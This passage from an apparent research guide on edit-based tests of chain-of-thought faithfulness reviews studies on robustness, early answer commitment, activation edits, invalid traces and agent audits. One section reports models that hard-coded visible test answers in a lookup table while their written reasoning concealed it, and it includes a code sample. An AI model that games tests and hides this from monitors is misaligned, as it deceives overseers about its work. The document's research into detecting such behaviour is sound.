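The method's overall accuracy hardly changed, but the headline rate more than doubled. Nakamura attributes the rise to the corrected matching. But the prompts and outputs were also new, so the published figures do not separate the effects of the three changes. Two other findings disappeared. The method no longer lost accuracy on longer proofs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced the withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4, followed the renamed chain.

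A rate that counts problems with at least one flagged step is especially sensitive to scoring errors. If a program wrongly flags one step in ten, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one step in 34% of four-step problems. It is safer to report the rate per step as well.

Even the corrected version leaves some steps without a score. In the main analysis, the parser could not read the outputs needed for 124 of 1,031 step-premise pairs, and nine proof steps had no counterpart in the model's reasoning. When Nakamura counted all unscored pairs as if the method had found no dependency, the F1 score fell from 0.806 to 0.703, a lower bound that shows how much the result could depend on the missing cases.

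GPT-4o's wording varied slightly between runs even with random sampling turned off, and this accounted for 36 of the method's 39 false detections. An evaluator can estimate how common this variation is by running each unedited prompt twice and counting how often the answer or the step changes.

Nakamura published every prompt and output, so others can rescore the responses without running the models again. They could also check the altered prompts for faults like the repeated prefix, which would not appear in a table of final scores.

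### What to publish with a compliance rate

Anyone publishing an edit test should state:

- how many cases they started with, and how many they dropped at each stage and why
- compliance over all cases, alongside any rate for correct or consistent cases only
- separate counts of implied, original, other and unreadable answers for each model
- the number of possible answers and the compliance rate expected from guessing
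- the results of placebo edits for each model
- whether the model continued from its own edited trace or solved a new task
- how they matched steps to the reference solution, and how many they could not match
- confidence intervals, and how much the results vary when they repeat a run
- where readers can find the prompts, the raw responses and a record of corrections

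## What a pass or a failure says about the model

The executor calculates its answer without using the model that writes the steps. When the model gives the answer the edited steps imply, such as $52 in the pens problem with 78 pens left, its output matches the executor's, but many different computations could have produced that output. A failure, such as repeating the original $44, also has several possible explanations, and the evaluator needs further tests to choose between them.

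### Rival explanations and their controls

A model can pass by copying the replayed total, which the evaluator prevents by deleting every line that depends on the edited one. It can also pass because it is good at the edited task, even if it got its original answer of $44 straight from the question. To check for this, the evaluator can ask the original question and allow no written steps. A model that can't find $44 this way probably needed its steps, but if it can, the pass shows only that it can use them.

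A failure has at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Ask the original question with no written steps | The model still answers $44 |
| Miscalculation | Remove the question and give only the remaining calculation, starting from 78 | The model does not answer $52 |
| Mistranslation of the steps into a program | Have a person work out the answer from the edited text | The person and the program disagree |
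| Justified correction | Let the model keep writing after the edit | The model states that 66 is right and recalculates |

Bypass and correction are the hardest to separate, because a model that has to answer immediately produces no text showing whether it rejected the 78. The evaluator can still test whether the failures depend on the question by removing the statement that the shop sold 30 pens. Without it, the model can neither recover the 66 nor detect that 78 is wrong. Failures that disappear after this change came from bypass or correction, while any that remain point to miscalculation or a bad translation.

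### When the model corrects a false step

If the model reads "Pens left: 78", writes "Wait, 96 minus 30 is 66", and answers $44, it fails an edit test. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) count the same behaviour as a success.

The researchers used problems that all nine of their open models could solve: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and altered it in seven ways. Some alterations were harmless, such as a correct step from another model. Others added noise, a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The model then continued from the altered text eight times and counted as robust on a problem if at least five continuations reached the correct answer.

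Most of the models recovered almost every time. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. With alterations 30% of the way through the reasoning, QwQ-32B was robust on 99.3% of problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 65.3%. When QwQ-32B took over the small model's altered reasoning, it still reached 97.1%.

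Von Recum and colleagues attribute much of this recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. But adding "Wait" did little after a wrong step, the alteration that matters most here, perhaps because models already recovered from most wrong steps. On logic problems altered at the 10% point, it raised robustness by 0.9 percentage points after a wrong step and by 20.5 after a passage on an unrelated topic.

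Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. It also removed much of the expressed doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style. An evaluator who uses rewording as a placebo edit should therefore keep it small, because it may change how the model reasons.

Some of the "wrong" steps may not have been wrong. One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it. In the example of a wrong step, the new number is 500 plus the original, and this equals 12 less than nine times the original. That is correct and leads to the answer, 64. If the language model that wrote the errors often failed to produce one, the robustness scores for this alteration are too high. The invented fact for the same problem contradicts the question. No number satisfies both,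 so a model that accepted the fact would have no implied answer to give.

*Project Ariadne*, by contrast, counts recovery against the model. In one audit, an agent had to start from a premise that denied human-caused climate change, and it ended with almost the same answer as before. The framework counts this as a violation, and the paper calls such behaviour beneficial for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness.

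The robustness reading is right when the edited step is false and the user wants a correct answer. An agent that accepted the denial of climate change, for example, would be worse. The faithfulness reading is right when the model returns to its old answer without saying so, because the written steps lead to a different answer. It is also right when the new value is true by the terms of the task, because the model then has nothing to correct.

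An open correction fits neither label well. If the model writes that 66 is the right number and then answers $44, its answer follows from its final text. The evaluator can confirm this by executing the corrected steps, and should count such cases separately. Von Recum and colleagues scored only final answers, so their robustness figures include both open and silent corrections. The rise in doubt suggests that many of the corrections were open.

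### How late in the chain a step still matters

An edit cannot change an answer that the model has already settled. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the point at which this happens. They corrupted one step, deleted the steps after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The preference is the gap between the network's score for the correct answer and its score for the best alternative, scaled so that different models are comparable. If LD is this gap, the loss is

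NLDD = 100 × (LD before − LD after) / |LD before|

If the gap falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. If it grows from 4 to 5, the loss is −25%, so the corrupted step made the model more confident in the correct answer.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on GSM8K | 96.7% | 96.1% | 61.5% |
| Loss on ProntoQA | 20.6% | 84.3% | −52.5% |
| Accuracy on ProntoQA | 100% | 100% | 99% |
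| Most influential step, GSM8K (of 8) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Most influential step, bracket matching (of 12) | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Most influential step, ProntoQA (of 16) | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Gemma's result on ProntoQA is the most striking. The model answered almost every question correctly, and corrupting its reasoning made it more confident. Ye and colleagues conclude that its written steps were a rationalisation, but the wording of the corruptions may be a simpler explanation. The questions have true-or-false answers, and a typical corruption changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The added negation could push the model towards "false", which is sometimes the correct answer.

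Ye and colleagues also report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and then drops sharply. Their own results only partly support this. Three of the nine peaks in the table fall in that range, all at 75%. For two of the models on ProntoQA, the last step is the most influential, so influence cannot drop afterwards. As they acknowledge, a small loss at a late step could mean either that the model makes little use of that step or that the earlier steps were already enough, and their design does not separate the two.

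In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) studied early commitment without access to the model's internals. They cut each chain at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had the model continue freely eight times from each cut. They counted the answer as recoverable once at least six or seven of the eight continuations were correct, depending on the model. By this measure, 52% to 88% of the reasoning came after the answer was recoverable.

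Recoverability at 10% may mostly reflect that the model can solve the problem, because a free continuation can contain all the reasoning the problem needs. Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode solved 82% of the mathematics problems in a single complete run, so it would probably succeed often even when given no reasoning to start from. Recoverability therefore does not establish that most of the reasoning is for show. Wang and Zhu describe their measure as behavioural and make no claim with it about internal states, although they write in their subtitle that models "know the answer before they can say it".

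A second result bears directly on edit tests. They also forced an immediate answer at each cut by adding the words "Therefore, the final answer is". At the 10% cut, Qwen3-32B could recover the answer to 208 of the 500 problems when it continued freely, but got them wrong when forced. On one of these, computing 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100, all eight free continuations gave −50, but the forced answer was 50. The gap shrank from 54 percentage points at the 10% cut to less than 5 at 70%.

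An evaluator who edits an early step and then forces an answer may therefore cause the failure by interrupting the model. As a control, the evaluator can force an answer from the unedited text at the same point. If the model gets that wrong too, we can infer little about the edited step from its failure after the edit.

### An edit inside the network

Some models compute from what they have written. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. They left the written text unchanged and edited the activations at the current state to represent the opposite hidden bit. Because the rule for each move is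 known, the edited state and the next move determine what the next state should be.

After an edit, the model's next state matched the one the edit implied in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after similar random edits. A copy trained on the same moves but only with final answers stayed at chance, as did the original model. Training on written states had therefore created an internal value that later steps read and updated. The result held in a second model family, at 93% and 94%.

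The researchers ran two controls to check whether the edit had merely planted an answer. First, they kept the edited state and changed the next move, and the predicted state changed to match. Second, they copied in activations from another run, in which the same state had led to a different result. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases rather than repeating the other run's result.

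The first control also works for text. After changing the number of pens left to 78, the evaluator can raise the price of a set in the question from $4 to $5, which changes the implied answer to $65. A model that answers $52 at the old price and $65 at the new one is very probably calculating from the edited line.

The same study shows that two interventions can produce similar answers through different internal changes, so a changed answer is weak evidence about the computation behind it. Shih and colleagues also used a common steering method, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. It produced the desired next state in 64% of cases under the first set of rules, compared with 80% for their own edit. But at most 13% of this vector's strength lay in the part of the activations that held the state.

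These models learned a small artificial task, and their training rewarded them for writing each state correctly. The results show that a model can use its written steps to compute an answer, but not that models usually do. The effect was weaker when the models wrote their own traces, with the final answer following the edited state in 72% and 85% of cases, counting only runs that were correct up to the edit.

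### Correct answers from invalid traces

If training on correct traces can make a model use them, one might expect meaningless traces to be useless. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, whose co-authors include Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, found otherwise. They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* gives each cell a total

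f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h an estimate of the moves still needed. It always explores the open cell with the lowest total next. If the goal is at (5, 7), a cell at (3, 2) is two columns and five rows away, so h is 7. If it took three moves to get there, f is 10.

The trace records each cell, along with both numbers, when the algorithm adds it to the open list or closes it. A program can therefore check a model's trace line by line and the final path separately. The two checks often gave different results. Models trained only on correct traces produced correct paths after invalid traces. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised accuracy but did not consistently improve trace validity, and sometimes lowered it.

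Valmeekam and colleagues then trained models on mazes paired with traces from other, unrelated mazes. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. *Position* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made even the models with swapped traces more accurate, while the validity of their traces stayed very low.

Swapped traces do not help on every task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on generated word problems with a known dependency graph. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

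| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 | Accuracy, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |

The models with swapped traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but did little better than guessing on the longest. Without a relevant trace, they could apparently work out only short problems, which is consistent with bypass. The model with shuffled traces was as accurate as the model with correct traces, even though none of the traces it wrote passed the checker. A scrambled sentence may still contain the values the model needs, so the model could be using a trace that no executor accepts. Puduppully and colleagues warn that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning.

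Even the model trained on correct traces wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. More than half of these invalid traces had no error in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantity in a step. In one problem, a marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). When counting the organs in each manatee, a trace could add the number of manatees to the 18 instead of the number of salivary glands, and nobody would see the mistake from the numbers because both are 21.

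An edit would expose the mistaken step. If the evaluator changes the number of glands to 6, the count should change, but the step in the trace still adds 21 and 18. The evaluator must then decide whether to compute the implied answer from the problem's graph or from the graph of what the model wrote. A test of faithfulness should use the model's graph, because otherwise a model that follows its own mistaken step exactly will fail.

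*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends checking mechanically whether reasoning is valid, wherever possible, rather than judging whether it looks plausible. The maze and word-problem results support this advice because traces that looked plausible were often invalid.

### Programs that hide where their answers come from

Even when the answers come from running a program that the model wrote, the program can conceal its basis. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained Gemma models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to store the expected results:

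```
if lines == CASE_1:
    return 'Yes'
if lines == CASE_2:
    return 'No'
```

In this example, the task was to decide whether one grid of symbols appears inside another. The program lists all eight visible inputs in a table and never compares the grids, despite a comment in the prompt against storing the test inputs this way. The model's written reasoning contains only general remarks about debugging, with no mention of the table. During training, the pass rate on the visible tests rose to nearly 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%.

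This program would pass an edit test perfectly. If the evaluator changes the first 'Yes' to 'No', the output for the first case changes exactly as the edit implies. The output depends on that entry, but the entry came from the test file, not from a method for solving the problem. Changing the input, as the hidden tests do, reveals more because the program has no stored answer for a grid that is not in its table.

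Jia and colleagues distinguish three properties of reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the question adds no further information about the answer, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. An edit test measures only necessity. Reasoning can therefore pass and still leave out something important, such as that the model read the answers from the tests.

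They also changed the training so that only the reasoning text directly shaped each update to the model. The lookup table then appeared in the written reasoning much more often. The model still cheated, but a monitor could now detect the cheating.

### Questions without one implied answer

All of these tests need a rule that gives the correct answer after an edit, but some tasks have more than one correct answer. In a maze with loops, for example, several paths may lead to the goal. If an evaluator edits a trace to block one cell, a program can check whether the model's new path is legal and avoids that cell, but it cannot require one particular path. This makes the test weaker, because a model that ignored the edit may pass by choosing a path that happens to avoid the cell.

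Ambiguous wording causes a similar problem. "Ann told Beth that she had won" has two readings, so a change to the winner's prize could affect either person. The evaluator can run both readings and accept either answer, or rewrite the sentence so that it has only one reading. Rewriting leaves one correct answer but removes the ambiguity the model had to handle.

Judgement is even harder to test, because an edited step may not imply a particular answer. Suppose a model recommends a job applicant, and one of its steps is that she has led a large team. If the evaluator changes this to a small team, the model might reasonably still recommend her. A scoring rule, such as two points for a large team and one for a small one, would imply an answer, but the test would then measure whether the model follows the rule. Without a rule, the evaluator can run the model many times and check whether its recommendations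 shift, as with resampled text, but can't call any single answer wrong.

### Agents in changing environments

An agent's steps affect the world, and the world's response affects its later steps. Suppose an agent has to keep 100 items in stock. It reads that 66 are left, writes "Order 34" and sends the order to a supplier. If the evaluator changes the 66 to 78 in the agent's notes, the evaluator can easily compute the new order, 22, but everything after that depends on the supplier. The supplier's logged reply confirms an order for 34 items, so it no longer fits. Sending the new order to the real supplier would place a real order, and the price may differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

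A full replay would need a copy of the environment that the evaluator can restore to its state just before the edited step. Every tool would have to run again on the new actions, with the same clock, random numbers and outside events. Other people or agents would have to respond to the changed actions, and no program determines what they would do. This is feasible in a simulated warehouse but rarely in a live one. In a live system, the evaluator can still stop the agent before it acts and test only its next action, in this case whether it orders 22.

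*Project Ariadne* proposes a way to audit agents, but it does not execute its edits in this sense. A second language model writes a contradictory step, and the agent continues to a new answer. A third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rates how similar the new answer is in meaning to the original. The faithfulness score is 1 minus this similarity. No program works out what the contradictory step implies, so an agent that becomes confused and gives an unrelated answer scores as highly as one that follows the edit correctly.

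The experiments tested an agent based on GPT-4o on questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. As reported, they did not require the agent to act on an environment that changes in response. The violation rate was 96% for science and 20% for mathematics, but the edits in science often contradicted well-known facts. The paper notes that the agent often detected the contradiction and returned to what it had learned in training, so many of these violations may be justified corrections. It is also unclear how many cases the results cover, since the paper describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall violation rate of 77% on 30 audited traces.
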